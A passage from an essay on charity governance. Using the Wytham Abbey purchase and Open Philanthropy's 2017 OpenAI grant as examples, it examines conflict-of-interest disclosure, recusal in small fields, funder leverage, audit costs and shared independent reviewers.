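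### Funders and the 2017 grant to OpenAI

At Wytham Abbey, a funder did more than the regulator to end the spending. Its grant set a condition for selling the property, and the funder later decided to stop paying. This limited the losses but came too late to prevent most of them.

A funder can also have conflicts of interest, as Open Philanthropy did when it recommended $30 million for OpenAI in 2017. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, describes the grant as $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it chose. Holden Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. The public write-up disclosed that he was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister.

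That disclosure let outsiders consider the relationship when they judged the grant, and critics have been able to cite it ever since. But readers learned about the relationship too late to stop the grant, and they couldn't tell whether Open Philanthropy would have made the same decision without it. The disclosure also didn't remove the conflict, since Karnofsky would now help oversee his future brother-in-law's employer. Nor could it cover the financial interests that arose later, because in 2017 OpenAI staff had no shares and Anthropic, where the family now has a fortune, didn't exist.

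In August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publicly disclosing personal ties between its staff and grantees, and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that some of them had unnecessarily infringed on the privacy of staff and grantees. It also argues that refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of the best opportunities.

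Grant investigators still had to disclose their ties internally. In the summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, Open Philanthropy asks them to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and others, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides what each conflict requires. The investigator may only have to tell the people who approve the grant, or may have to accept an independent reviewer or withdraw from the investigation.

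Unlike the 2017 write-up, private disclosure reaches people who can still refuse the grant. But the disclosure experiments suggest that these people may not discount the investigator's advice enough, and outsiders can't see how often the foundation demands more than disclosure. Without naming anyone, the foundation could publish yearly totals, such as how many grants involved a close tie, how many of those had an independent reviewer, and how many it rejected.

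Defenders of the policy can fairly say that the field is too small for strict recusal. Suppose a foundation has six grantmakers, each with close ties to 40 percent of the groups that apply. If their ties were independent of each other, all six would have a conflict over only 0.4 percent of applicants, and an average of 3.6 would be free to assess any application. In the worst case, all six would have ties to the same groups, and the foundation would need outside reviewers for 40 percent of applicants. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because many grantmakers have ties to the same well-known groups. Even a grantmaker with no ties to a group may not want to reject a colleague's friend.

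The force of a funder's threat to leave also depends on how much the group needs the money. Ten million dollars a year mattered to OpenAI in 2017 but would hardly matter to a company that raises billions. A small AI safety charity might have to close if Coefficient Giving withdrew. That dependence makes the funder's conditions very effective, but it also makes the charity reluctant to disagree when the funder is wrong.

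### Costs and possible remedies

Audits and pay reviews take up a larger share of a small charity's budget. If an audit costs $20,000 and a pay review $5,000, a charity with a budget of $800,000 would spend about 3 percent of it on them, compared with 0.3 percent at a charity ten times the size. A funder could reasonably pay for both, or require them only of charities above a certain budget. Asking an executive to leave the room, by contrast, costs nothing, and Harris and colleagues note that having the board read the tax return takes only the members' time.

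The harm from delay is harder to estimate. An independent reviewer might need two months to assess a grant, and by then a candidate may have taken another job or a law may have passed. In late 2021, Open Philanthropy tended to approve ready-made proposals, which avoided such losses but also helped the Abbey purchase get approved. A funder could approve urgent salaries quickly and reserve slower reviews for purchases that are expensive and hard to reverse, such as buildings.

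Board members from outside the field would be less likely to share the director's friends and assumptions, but they might misjudge the work. An accountant who has never heard of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, could reject computing costs that researchers would find modest. But the accountant can ask what a cheaper office would cost, whether the charity looked for one, and who chose the salaries used for comparison when setting pay. A board could therefore let outsiders decide on pay and premises and leave research priorities to experts.

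There is little evidence on whether outside directors restrain insiders. *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards* (Wang and Elfenbein, 2026) examines what changes at US nonprofits after a business executive joins the board, but it focuses on how well they raise and manage money. Outside directors can also come to depend on the chief executive for information, especially if they meet only four times a year.

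Small charities could instead share a reviewer. If 15 of them hired one person for $150,000 a year, each would pay $10,000 and get about three weeks of the reviewer's time. The reviewer would see what similar groups pay for rent and salaries, which a single board rarely knows. But the reviewer has a reason to please the charities if they can dismiss him or her, and may hesitate to question the main funder's friends if that funder pays the salary. A fixed term of several years, paid for by several funders, would reduce both problems.

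Sharing oversight doesn't guarantee good financial controls. Effective Ventures hosts many projects under one set of trustees, but those projects shared a legal structure for years before it had a dedicated finance team. Charities that try a shared reviewer could test whether it helps by sending a random half of their large proposed purchases for review. They could then compare how often boards cancelled a reviewed or unreviewed purchase or chose something cheaper, and whether the staff's work suffered after those decisions.
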